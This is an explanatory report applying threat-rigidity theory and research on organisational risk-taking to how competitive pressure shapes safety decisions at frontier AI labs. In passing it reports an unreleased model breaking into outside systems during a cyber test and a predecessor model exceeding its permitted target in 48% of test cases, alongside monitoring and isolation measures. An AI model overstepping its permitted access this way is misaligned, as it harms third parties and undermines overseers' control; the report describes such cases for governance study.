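# Threat rigidity and what competitive pressure does to safety decisions at AI labs

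## What is a safety decision at an AI lab, and what can threaten a lab?

Threat rigidity is the tendency of people, groups and organizations under threat to narrow the information they take in, concentrate control and repeat well-learned responses. The idea comes from a 1981 theory about organizations in general, which was not developed with safety or AI in mind.

This report covers frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop AI models at or near the most capable level in existence. Such a company decides largely for itself whether a new model is safe enough to release, often while a rival is about to release something as good or better. A safety decision is any choice about testing, safeguards, release or delay, or about the rules that govern these. Examples include launching a model, giving testers one week instead of three, and rewording the company's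 rules.

### From training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a convenient model to follow because OpenAI published notes about it along the way. The end of training is hard to place at a precise moment, since staff test a model while colleagues are still improving it, and employees use it inside the company before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and each step from one stage to the next is a safety decision.

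The lab first has to find out what dangerous things the model can do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice published on August 7, reported that after a few days of internal tests and consultation of expert opinion, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. OpenAI's rules call for safeguards before release at the level below, "High", and during development as well at "Critical", according to the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI therefore paused the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new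 security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

A finding like that rests partly on judgment. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a rulebook from May 2026, staff begin with automated tests that stand in for the dangerous capability. These can help rule a danger out, but a high score does not prove the danger, so the company also weighs other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, before making a "holistic judgment". OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools or techniques may later draw more out of it. Testers with less time will tend to draw out less, which makes the model look safer than it is. The framework sets no minimum time for testing, so a lab in a hurry could easily cut a week from it, and an outsider would probably find that hard to notice.

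Anthropic (2026) describes slips of this sort on the web page for its own policy. By October 2024, it says, some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, a delay it said had improved the results. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It judged that the slips posed minimal risk.

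After assessing a model's capabilities, a lab turns to safeguards such as refusal training, input and output filters, monitors, and limits on who gets access. Testers attack these safeguards, and staff fix the weaknesses they find. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, described strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, whether they came from misuse or from the model itself. Earlier that summer, an unreleased OpenAI model had got into outside systems during an internal cyber test, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company affected. In response, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. By OpenAI's figures, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

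If too much risk remains, OpenAI's rule is not to deploy the model until further safeguards bring the risk down. At this point someone can stop or delay the launch, or the company can release the model with restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold, and the company restricted the model's most powerful cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's acknowledgment that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

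Outside testers examine a model, or the lab's case for its safety, but do not work for the lab. Forkast reported that Astra's outside testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research group Apollo Research. The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes this step optional, providing only that OpenAI "may" seek such input. OpenAI has since gone further in practice, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduced assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce who work on site under protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

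For outside reviewers, timing matters as much as access. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they receive the risk report within a week of its going to the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive after the board has finished considering the report. Anthropic wrote that it would try to move the review earlier. The policy requires outside review in only two cases. One is when a model can automate AI research to a defined degree and the public version of the report omits information that a safety researcher would need. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on Anthropic's board, asks for a review.

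Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final determination on the risk report and the plans that depend on it, then tell the board and the Trust. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, notes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the board and the Trust must also approve when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Final authority therefore rests with very few people even when there is no threat, so anyone looking for a further concentration of control under threat would have to look at whose views those people hear before they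 decide.

When a lab launches a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. In Astra's card, OpenAI described stricter isolation of the model, monitoring of all its work, including its reasoning, and an alignment test (a check that the model behaves as its makers intend) that it had to pass before employees could use it. A lab can publish a card late or with little detail. Even a complete card published on time comes out with the model, too late for readers to influence the release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, separate from any launch, in which it has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

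Astra took 27 days to go from the first public warning to the launch. Nobody can tell from the dates alone whether that was quick, because that depends on how long the same tests would have taken without a rival.

OpenAI has since proposed a much earlier stopping point. Under its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, developers would have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

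### Who writes the rules

Most of these steps come from rules that companies wrote themselves. A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

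The frameworks began as voluntary documents but now have some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet that requirement. But under the law, each company still sets its own thresholds and must describe how it does so. A lab that finds a rule inconvenient can therefore usually change it lawfully instead of taking the risk of breaking it.

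It is not hard for a lab to change its safety framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, several senior officials can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to a board committee "for oversight", and the company can publish them up to 30 days after the update. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. That count proves little about whether the rules are getting stricter or looser. One of the 2026 revisions gave the Trust the power to demand outside review, and another made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. But the frequent revisions do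 mean that setting the rules is itself an ongoing safety decision. In August 2026, while it was still assessing Astra, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### What counts as a threat

A threat is an expected loss of something vital. For a frontier lab, the vital things are money for the next round of training, researchers who know how to do it, paying customers, and a government that lets the company operate. Labs compete every week, and most of that competition endangers none of these, as when a rival tops a benchmark, a customer tries another product, or a lab sees a chance to gain ground. Competition becomes a threat when a lab's leaders expect to lose something the lab cannot do without.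 Outsiders have to infer what those leaders expect, so it would be a mistake to count every rival launch as a threat.

The most familiar thing that could threaten a lab is a rival's better model. Every other lab faced one in September 2026, when Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on unfamiliar problems, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested.

Funding and customers are harder to separate, since investors fund labs they expect to attract customers. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic that same month as preparing to sell shares at valuations that only ever-better models could justify, while trying to keep customers from leaving for cheaper models that anyone can download.

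A lab can also lose its staff. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, September 11, 2026) lists employee resignations among the events that came before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a safety pause coordinated with rivals. If anything, this pressure pushed towards caution, which is a reason not to assume that all threats make a lab hurry.

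Governments can threaten a lab directly. After Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and labeled the company a supply chain risk around the end of February 2026. Hours later, its competitor OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. This is the clearest example here of a threat in the strict sense, because Anthropic's loss had already begun.

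Rivalry between nations affects labs less directly, through what governments want from their own companies. President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in September 2026, when he repeated that he would not slow AI down.

### The puzzle

The labs' leaders openly acknowledge that these pressures affect safety. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. Altman said in September 2026 that putting more weight on safety would require sacrifices and would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards so that more careful companies would not fall behind. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds OpenAI's statement that a pause in September had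 put it at some competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic gives the fullest account of this reasoning. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company therefore declines to commit unilaterally to the measures it recommends for the whole industry, though it concedes that such a situation "has not yet arisen".

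These arguments all concern a lab that clearly sees the risk and what it would lose by waiting, and then chooses. They leave open whether pressure changes how the lab decides, meaning who takes part, what evidence they ask for and which options they consider. Suppose two labs face the same rival and release on the same day. One has waited for its outside testers and let its safety staff argue for a delay. At the other, three executives made the decision over a weekend, though the lab normally consults far more widely. Competition alone could explain the shared date, but it is less clear that it could explain why the second lab consulted so few people.

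## How is threat supposed to make an organization rigid?

In 1981 the management scholar Barry Staw and two of his doctoral students, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton, published an explanation of why people under pressure might consult fewer colleagues than usual, in a paper titled *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. Martins (2017) tested their theory in a doctoral thesis, *Threat Rigidity*.

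In the model, people see a change in their surroundings as a threat to something vital. They then take in less information, attending to fewer things, using fewer channels and simplifying what they hear. Control also tightens, with influence concentrated in fewer people higher in the hierarchy. Both changes make the dominant response, the best-learned action for that situation, more likely. If that action suits the problem, the threat shrinks and the pressure eases. Otherwise the threat grows, and the people in charge narrow their attention and tighten control further.

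Staw and colleagues treated the loss of information and the tightening of control as parallel effects. Martins points to evidence that the loss of information comes first and triggers the tightening of control. If so, a drop in consultation at a lab would be an earlier warning of rigidity than a change in who makes the decisions.

### Individuals, groups and organizations

In an individual, stress causes rigidity. An anxious person concentrates on whatever seems most important, stops noticing the rest and does what they have practiced most. Research on how threat affects thinking began after the Second World War, following reports that pilots who flew skillfully in peacetime often made critical mental errors and crashed in combat (Laycock, 2025, *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*). An engineer at a lab who gets a strange test result the night before a launch might similarly check only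 the usual causes.

In a group, threat adds social pressure to stress. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, this happens when members blame the threat on outsiders and believe they can win. They then pull together, back their existing leaders and press one another to agree. They also ignore unusual solutions and play down dissenting views.

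Staw and colleagues used this to reinterpret groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of why close-knit groups make bad decisions. Every case on which Janis built the theory involved an external threat, so the threat, rather than the closeness, may have led to the bad decisions. They also cited an experiment in which making groups more cohesive did not worsen their decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction.

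If members blame the threat on the group's own failings, or expect to lose, the prediction reverses. The group becomes less cohesive, its leaders lose influence, members dissent and control loosens. Psych Safety notes that later users of the theory have mostly forgotten this half of it, but it matters for AI labs. A rival's launch is an outside threat, and a lab that is slightly behind may well think it can catch up. A lab whose own model has just escaped a test and broken into someone else's systems has caused its own problem, so the theory implies more argument among its staff.

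An organization typically faces threats such as scarce resources, stronger competitors or a shrinking market. Thought Sparks' *How a Threatening Situation can turn Leaders into A**holes*, a newsletter essay that revisits the original paper, describes leaders facing demands for answers from employees, shareholders, fellow executives and reporters all at once. The leaders shut out what they take to be noise and fall back on what they know, partly because they are receiving more information than they can absorb.

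Leaders also centralize authority, make procedures more formal, cut costs and push for efficiency. In a study of how downsizing affects creative work, Amabile and Conti (1999) suggested threat-rigidity theory as a possible explanation for similar changes. Earlier research had found that declining organizations resist change and tend to behave rigidly, and that trust falls and fear rises in organizations cutting staff.

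The theory is awkward to apply to safety because Staw and colleagues treat more formality as a sign of tightening control. In a lab, though, a written release rule may be what prevents a hurried executive from skipping a test.

### What the theory rests on

Staw and colleagues reviewed existing experiments on stress in individuals, research on cohesion and conformity in groups, and studies of crisis and cutbacks in organizations. They collected no new data, and most of the evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. They acknowledged that these fields used overlapping but not equivalent ideas of threat and control, and that this made the review's conclusions more speculative than they would have liked.

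The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from people to companies. Stress can explain why a person's attention narrows, but a company has no nervous system, and it may centralize decisions simply because its chief executive wants to save money. According to Martins, Staw argued in 1991 that a writer can swap "individual" and "organization" in theories of this kind with almost no loss of meaning, but similar descriptions don't establish similar causes.

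The paper's business examples are companies that kept doing what they were used to doing. The Penn Central, the largest railroad in the United States, filed for bankruptcy in June 1970, two years after the merger that created it, according to American Heritage's *1970s Penn Central Railroad* (2026). Time's *The Biggest Bankruptcy Ever* reported at the time that it was the largest financial collapse in US corporate history. Staw and colleagues observed that the railroad kept paying dividends until its cash flow "dried up completely". Paying regular dividends is an ordinary habit for a large, established company, but it is dangerous when cash is short because each payment leaves the company with even less.

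The model includes a feedback loop in which an organization's old response to a threat makes the threat worse. Chrysler usually built large cars in long production runs, which lowers the cost of each car. When the oil crisis pushed up gasoline prices, the company continued long runs of its biggest and least fuel-efficient models until unsold cars piled up. The *Saturday Evening Post* magazine kept raising its prices as its circulation fell, which presumably drove away more readers.

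All of these companies repeated what they had done before, but the examples do not establish the rest of the model. Penn Central's dividend does not show whether its directors had stopped listening to their finance staff, or whether a smaller group than usual made the decision. The directors may have known how bad things were and paid the dividend to keep investors calm. Chrysler may have had few small cars ready to build, since a carmaker needs years to design one. American Heritage blames Penn Central's decline on government-set freight rates, union work rules and local taxes, so a more flexible board might have failed as well. The habit also backfired in every case, and a company that stuck to its habits under threat and did fine would have been less likely to be chosen as an example.

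### When rigidity helps

Staw and colleagues called rigidity two-edged because it raises both an organization's potential to survive and its potential to fail. When conditions change gradually, the response that worked last time will probably work again, and an organization that abandons it to improvise may do worse. But the old lessons no longer apply after a radical change, and repeating them makes the threat worse.

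Schminke, who modeled how organizations respond to threats in their environment, gives an air-raid siren as an example of a familiar threat. When it sounds, people on a military base start a set of complex activities they have already learned, without discussing what to do, and they are safer for it. A lab's closest equivalent might be a security team that shuts off a stolen account within minutes, which also should not wait for a discussion.

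Martins objects that the theory comes close to a tautology. Martins argues that a crisis is by nature different from earlier ones, and that it would not be much of a threat if an old response could safely deal with it. The air raid is a good counterexample because it is both familiar and deadly. Still, old habits do worse against new dangers. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a literature review for emergency planners, concluded that learned responses can be effective but often do harm when the threat is large, unforeseen and new.

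A frontier lab can face familiar and unfamiliar dangers at the same time. Its leaders have seen rivals launch better models before, and responding with a quick launch may well protect the lab's revenue. They are less familiar with what their own new model can do, and last year's tests may miss it. The habit of launching quickly could therefore help with the commercial threat while making the safety problem worse.

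How soon a threat will arrive may also matter. Martins describes work from 2000 by Barnett and Pratt, who separated imminent threats from long-term ones and proposed that an organization can respond to threat by generating knowledge and spreading control more widely. Martins thinks this is naive, because managers in a panic may not realize they have become rigid, and flexibility feels wrong to them. This objection is weaker when the threat is a year away. A lab that expects to fall behind next year has time to think about how it makes decisions, unlike one that expects a rival to launch on Thursday.

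### How researchers have used and tested it

The theory has been popular for four decades, but DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) found in *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review in the *Journal of Management*, that work citing it has not been faithful to its assumptions and core arguments, and that researchers have done little to develop it. They called for a clearer account of which threats produce rigidity, more study of the conditions under which it appears, and better methods for following its effects across levels and over time. Anyone applying the theory to AI labs faces the same large gaps.

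The meaning of "rigid" causes confusion. *Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* (2025), a study of Scandinavian managers' willingness to take risks with their business models, cites Mazzei and colleagues for the point that rigidity does not mean inaction. A rigid organization acts, but it defaults to earlier methods. Yet in the next paragraph, the study describes rigidity as "an inability to act". The difference matters here because a lab that releases models faster and faster under pressure is clearly able to act, but it could easily be rigid.

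Few researchers have tested the theory directly, and Martins describes the overall result as mixed. One difficulty is measurement. Alan Daly of the University of California San Diego developed an early questionnaire scale for threat rigidity, and shared the data behind it with Martins, who then ran a new survey. Martins lists five consequences of threat found across the literature:

- less information, and of poorer quality
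- tighter control
- less notice of things at the edge of attention
- a weaker ability to tell things apart
- a return to overlearned behavior

In the survey, threat rigidity affected companies' market orientation, which is roughly how closely they follow their customers and competitors. This gives the theory some support, but a questionnaire only measures how people see their organization. To find out whether decisions moved up the hierarchy, a researcher would need records of who decided what before and after the threat.

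Asija and Ringov, in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, used data that followed firms over time and a quasi-natural experiment, in which outside events rather than researchers change the conditions firms face. They found that the threat of losing knowledge can make a firm's research and development more rigid, though some firms stayed adaptive. A lab that fears losing its best researchers to a rival faces this kind of threat. The study covered research and development in general, so applying it to safety work is an inference.

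The strongest recent evidence against the theory concerns individuals. Laycock built a virtual world in which the threat came from the decision task itself, whereas many earlier experiments had used threat as a distraction. People under threat took longer to improve and scored lower in the final trials, as the theory would suggest. But they were also less likely to stick with a choice, and they responded more to short-term rewards. In another learning experiment, where the right answer could change, people under threat learned faster from feedback and relied more on what they currently believed. Laycock concludes that threat makes people more responsive to rewards, contrary to threat rigidity.

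I don't think this is a refutation, because Laycock's participants were learning unfamiliar tasks and had no well-practiced response to fall back on. Relying more on current beliefs also looks somewhat like rigidity. Still, the results suggest that pressure can also harm decisions without making people rigid. A lab's leaders might drop their plans every time a rival releases something and chase whatever seems to be working that week, which would also be bad for safety.

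### Three predictions for a frontier lab

The predictions below are inferences from the 1981 model. Each needs a possible observation that would count against it, because otherwise almost any behavior at a busy company could be called rigidity.

The control prediction is that safety decisions move to fewer and more senior people under threat. Because final authority is already near the top, the change would have to appear in who takes part before the final decision. For example, executives might settle a launch date before the internal safety group has met. The prediction would fail if a lab under serious threat from a rival instead involved more people in the decision, such as by giving its safety staff a new veto over the launch.

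This test is fair only if the lab's leaders blame outsiders for the threat and expect to win, because otherwise the model predicts looser control. A researcher has to establish what the leaders believed before looking at what they did, because someone who already knows what they did can attribute to them whatever beliefs make the theory fit.

On information, the model predicts that decision-makers under threat gather less evidence, consult fewer sources and hear less dissent. This prediction would be wrong if a threatened lab tested for longer, brought in more outside testers and had its leaders hear the best case against release before they decided. More test results alone would not disprove it, because overload is one cause of narrowed attention in the model. A lab could run more automated tests than ever while its executives read a one-page summary.

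The routine prediction is that a threatened lab will do more of what it already does by habit, whether or not the habit fits the new situation. If a lab responded to a rival's launch with something it had never tried, such as giving that rival its unreleased model for joint testing, that would be evidence against the prediction. Thought Sparks points to social science research suggesting that spelling out a threat is sometimes the only way to free up critical resources, but more spending would not be evidence against the prediction, because a lab could easily spend those resources on a larger version of its usual training run.

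Habit alone is weak evidence of threat rigidity, however. Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, argued that organizations act unreflectively most of the time and mainly change their programs in small steps that make sense to top managers. If so, a lab would show plenty of habit even without a threat. The routine prediction holds only if the habit gets stronger when the threat arrives.

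### Which habit wins?

Even if all of these predictions held, they would not show whether threat makes a lab less safe. The threat-rigidity model implies that a threatened lab will fall back on its dominant response, but it does not specify what that response is. If the response is to train a larger model, run the usual tests and release it, threat erodes safety, because staff treat anything that interrupts the sequence as an obstacle. But if the lab has drilled its staff to stop whenever a model crosses a danger threshold, threat may preserve safety, because stopping has become automatic.

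There are reasons to expect "scale and ship" to be the stronger habit. Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues (2012), in *Managerial autism*, studied Australian firms that grew rapidly between 2005 and 2010. By Martins's account, the young firms among their five cases were more flexible in a crisis because they had no past successes to repeat. Frontier labs are young too, but they have had enormous success with one method. They have also had far more practice launching than calling off a launch. Safety rules change so often that staff have little time to learn any version by heart, though the basic steps may well have stayed the same.

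A lab may also contain several dominant responses. Its researchers are used to scaling models, its product staff to shipping them and its safety staff to testing them. Which response prevails under threat could depend on who ends up in control. If authority moves to executives who have spent years launching products, the safety team's training will matter less, however good it is. The same concentration of control could protect the tests if the person who gains authority has spent years running safety reviews.

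Practice can change what people fall back on under threat. In *Reexamining threat rigidity*, Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009) drew on theory and earlier findings to conclude that two approaches can reduce rigid responses. One is the principles behind high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with few serious accidents. The other is crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and question the captain. In both, people rehearse speaking up until it becomes routine. A lab could do the same by having someone argue against every release, including the easy ones, so that the practice is already established when a rival launches.

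Safety habits can also decay. If staff skip a check several times and nothing goes wrong, skipping it may become the habit, a process called normalization of deviance. A lab's written procedures are therefore poor evidence of its dominant response. When no rival is pressing, researchers could get better evidence by recording how often staff complete a check, how quickly they start it without being told, and whether they have ever stopped a launch because of it. They would have to do this before the threat arrives, because afterwards they could pick a habit to fit whatever the lab did.

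## When does threat make organizations cautious, and when reckless?

Threat rigidity implies that a company in trouble will cling to what it knows, whereas two better-known theories imply that it will gamble. This matters for AI labs because a lab that sticks to familiar methods when it falls behind poses a different problem from one that stakes everything on one enormous training run.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how individuals choose between gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, often what they have now. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Someone facing a certain loss of $500 will therefore often prefer a coin flip between losing $1,000 and losing nothing, though the same person would take a certain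 gain of $500 over a coin flip for $1,000.

The behavioral theory of the firm, from a 1963 book by Richard Cyert and James March, leads to a similar conclusion about companies. Managers judge success or failure against an aspiration level, which they base on the company's past performance or that of its rivals. When results fall below that level, they search for remedies and become more willing to accept risky ones.

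Threat rigidity theory predicts that the same bad results will lead to less risk-taking, because managers see a danger to something vital, and stress keeps them from thinking of bold alternatives. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, describe another reason for caution, from the psychologist Lola Lopes. Most people want security as well as improvement, so a manager might think of a bold plan and still turn it down. An outsider would see the same caution in both cases, but only the manager who could not think of the plan is rigid in the sense of the 1981 theory.

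Audia and Greve found only six studies of how performance below the aspiration level affected the risks firms took. Four suggested that firms took more risks and two suggested that they took fewer, though the researchers in both of those studies had predicted more.

### Does prospect theory really predict gambling?

Management researchers usually take prospect theory to mean that a company below its target seeks risk. Bromiley and Rau (2022), in *Some Problems in Using Prospect Theory to Explain Strategic Management Issues*, argue that this follows only under assumptions those researchers rarely state, namely that every possible outcome is a loss relative to the reference point and fairly close to it. The preference for risk fades far from the reference point, and the inference does not cover gambles that could end in either a gain or a loss.

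In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person values a gain of x at about x^0.88 and a loss of x at about −2.25 × x^0.88. Suppose a company's managers value results above or below their target in the same way, with x in millions of dollars, and have three options that each fall $10 million short on average. The comparison below leaves out the theory's adjustment of probabilities.

| Option | Value to the managers |
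|---|---|
| Certain shortfall of 10 | −17.1 |
| Coin flip between meeting the target and falling 20 short | −15.7 |
| Coin flip between beating the target by 20 and falling 40 short | −21.9 |

These managers would take the gamble that could at best bring them level, but refuse the one that could put them well ahead. So for a lab behind its rivals, prospect theory fits taking chances to catch up better than it fits betting on a project that might either win the race or ruin the company.

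Managers may not think this way at all. Kahneman and Tversky gave people simple choices with stated probabilities, but nobody tells a chief executive the probability that a new model will sell. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), March and Shapira reviewed studies of executives and concluded that managers pay little attention to probability estimates. Their decisions depend heavily on which critical performance target they are focused on. They also distinguish sharply between gambling and taking risks, which they regard as part of the job.

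### Two lines to watch

In 1992 March and Shapira proposed that how much risk managers take depends on which of two targets they are watching: the aspiration level or the survival point, which is the performance level below which the organization would fail. In this shifting-focus model, managers watching the aspiration level see poor results as a gap they can close and take more risk as the gap widens, while those watching the survival point see the same results as a step towards failure and take less.

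Without a rule for when attention shifts, the model could explain any result after the fact. Audia and Greve proposed that managers focus on whichever is closer, their aspiration level or the point at which the company would fail, and that large resources lower the failure point. Suppose two companies both aim for a 10% return and earn 4%. One has enough cash and property to survive a year of returns as low as −30%, while the other would fail at zero. Both are 6 points below their aspiration level, but the rich company is 34 points from failure and the poor one only 4, so the rich company's managers focus on the aspiration level and the poor one's on survival. If returns then fall to 2%, the rich company should take more risks and the poor one fewer.

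In this account, both older predictions hold, but for different companies. Threat rigidity would describe organizations that one bad year could put out of business, and the behavioral theory would describe those that could survive several bad years.

### Eleven shipbuilders

Audia and Greve tested this on Japanese shipbuilders listed on the Tokyo and Osaka stock exchanges from 1974 to 1995. They had complete data on 11 firms, totaling 178 annual observations. The decision they studied was whether to expand a factory. Expanding was risky because shipyard machinery is specialized and hard to move, demand for ships swings widely, and the firms guaranteed their workers lifetime employment. A shipbuilder that expanded at the wrong time was stuck with the cost.

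They measured performance mainly as return on equity, the profit a company makes on its owners' money, and return on assets. They compared each year's figure with an aspiration level based on the company's own past performance. For return on equity, the best-fitting version gave about 90% of the weight to the latest result and 10% to the previous aspiration level, so a firm was below its aspiration level mostly when it was doing worse than it had been recently.

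For all firms together, a shortfall in return on equity had no clear effect on investment in machinery. That average hid opposite reactions. When Audia and Greve let the effect vary with size, the slope below the aspiration level came out as

0.744 − 3.414s

where s is the logarithm of the number of employees, rescaled so that the smallest firm (Naikai, with 538 employees) scores 0 and the largest (Mitsubishi, with 78,104) scores 1.

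Performance below the aspiration level enters the equation as a negative number, so a positive slope means that a deeper shortfall goes with less machinery (caution), and a negative slope means that it goes with more (risk-taking). For Naikai the slope is 0.744. If its return on equity fell 10 percentage points short of its aspiration level, the model implies about 7% less machinery than it would otherwise have had. For Mitsubishi the slope is 0.744 − 3.414, or −2.670, and the same shortfall implies about 31% more.

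The slope changes sign where s is about 0.22, or roughly 1,600 employees. This threshold is much less certain than the direction of the size effect, because it depends on how expansion is measured. Audia and Greve also built a broader measure of expansion that combined machinery, other physical assets and the number of workers. The same calculation on their estimates for that measure puts the change at about 6,600 employees. The average firm in the data had a size score of 0.34, or about 2,900 employees, so it falls on the bold side by one measure and on the cautious side by the other.

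The difference between small and large firms remained after Audia and Greve controlled for operating cash flow, so lack of cash alone probably doesn't explain why small firms held back. They also found that expansion was more dangerous for small firms, because it significantly raised their debts and the share of their cash that went on interest, and did neither at large firms. This supports the idea that small firms had more to fear, but it also means their caution may simply have been sensible. Investment figures can't show whether managers had stopped considering alternatives or had considered them carefully and declined.

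The sample is also small, with only 11 firms, and the evidence on small firms comes from the few smallest. It leaves out another 12 Japanese builders of medium and large ships, which were not publicly listed and whose accounts Audia and Greve could not get. Larger shipbuilders were also far more diversified, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from their other businesses. That would matter when comparing an independent AI lab with one inside a profitable technology company.

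Audia and Greve's most important result for races is that shipbuilders reacted to doing worse than their own past, but not detectably to doing worse than their competitors. Comparing each firm with the average performance of the others that year showed no significant effect on expansion. If labs behaved like shipbuilders, a rival's better model would change little until it began to hurt a lab's own results.

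Labs may well behave differently from shipbuilders. Audia and Greve suggest that managers compare their company with rivals when they see the companies as alike, and that shipyards differ widely. Greve's earlier study of radio stations, which are much more alike, found strong effects of performance relative to others. Frontier labs run the same benchmarks and sell to many of the same customers, so radio stations are probably the better comparison. But that is an argument by analogy, and the shipbuilding data don't support the common assumption that falling behind a rival alone makes a company take more risk.

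### Wanting to gamble and being able to

Swedish data support part of the shipyard pattern. Among 23,286 new firms, the youngest and smallest slowed their growth when their performance was disappointing, while larger and older firms sped theirs up.

*Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival* (Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie, 2016) followed 14,760 new Swedish professional services firms for their first eight years or until they closed. Most had started with fewer than two employees. When survival was in doubt, their owners were more likely to try to grow than to close, especially as the firm got older. Owners of larger firms in the same position were less likely to close, but also less likely to try to grow. The shifting-focus model would instead predict that tiny firms close to failure are the most cautious.

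Part of the explanation may be that growth costs some businesses more than others. A struggling consultancy that hires a second consultant risks a few months' salary, while a struggling shipyard may be paying for new machinery for years. Another part may be that the owners Wennberg and colleagues studied could close the business and do something else, whereas the managers of a listed shipbuilder were choosing how much to invest in a company that would carry on either way.

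Ref, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Motivation and Ability*, offer a more general answer by separating the wish to take risks from the means to do so. Using experiments and company records, they found that as performance falls further below the aspiration level, the wish rises, levels off and then rises again. The means shrink at the same time, because a company that has lost a lot of money has little left to risk. Actual risk-taking therefore peaks when performance is moderately bad, because the company has some reason to take risks and can still do so.

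Audia and Greve inferred from the small shipyards' behavior that their managers had become averse to risk. On Ref and colleagues' account, however, managers in the worst trouble may want to gamble more than anyone but lack the money. Controlling for a year's cash flow does not rule this out, since a firm may have cash coming in and still be unable to borrow for a new dock. If the account is right, a desperate company stays cautious only about risks that cost money up front.

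### More money, same routines

So far, risk-taking has meant spending. But a company can look both reckless and rigid when it spends boldly on something it has always done. Clark Gilbert of Harvard Business School found this in *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), a study of eight newspapers facing the internet.

Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change where money goes, from routine rigidity, a failure to change what people do with it. At newspapers, a sense of threat reduced the first but increased the second. Managers spent little on online news until they saw it as a threat to the print business. They then invested large sums, but they also centralized authority, experimented less and relied on the resources they already had. As a result, their websites closely resembled the printed paper.

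The newspapers that escaped this had brought in people from outside the business when deciding how to organize the online venture, and those outsiders encouraged them to separate it from the print operation. Staff in the separate unit could then treat the internet as an opportunity and try things a newspaper would not have tried, while the parent company kept funding them out of fear. A study of eight newspapers can't establish that separation caused the difference, because managers who agreed to it may already have been more flexible. Still, Gilbert followed the process inside the companies, which studies based on accounting data can't do.

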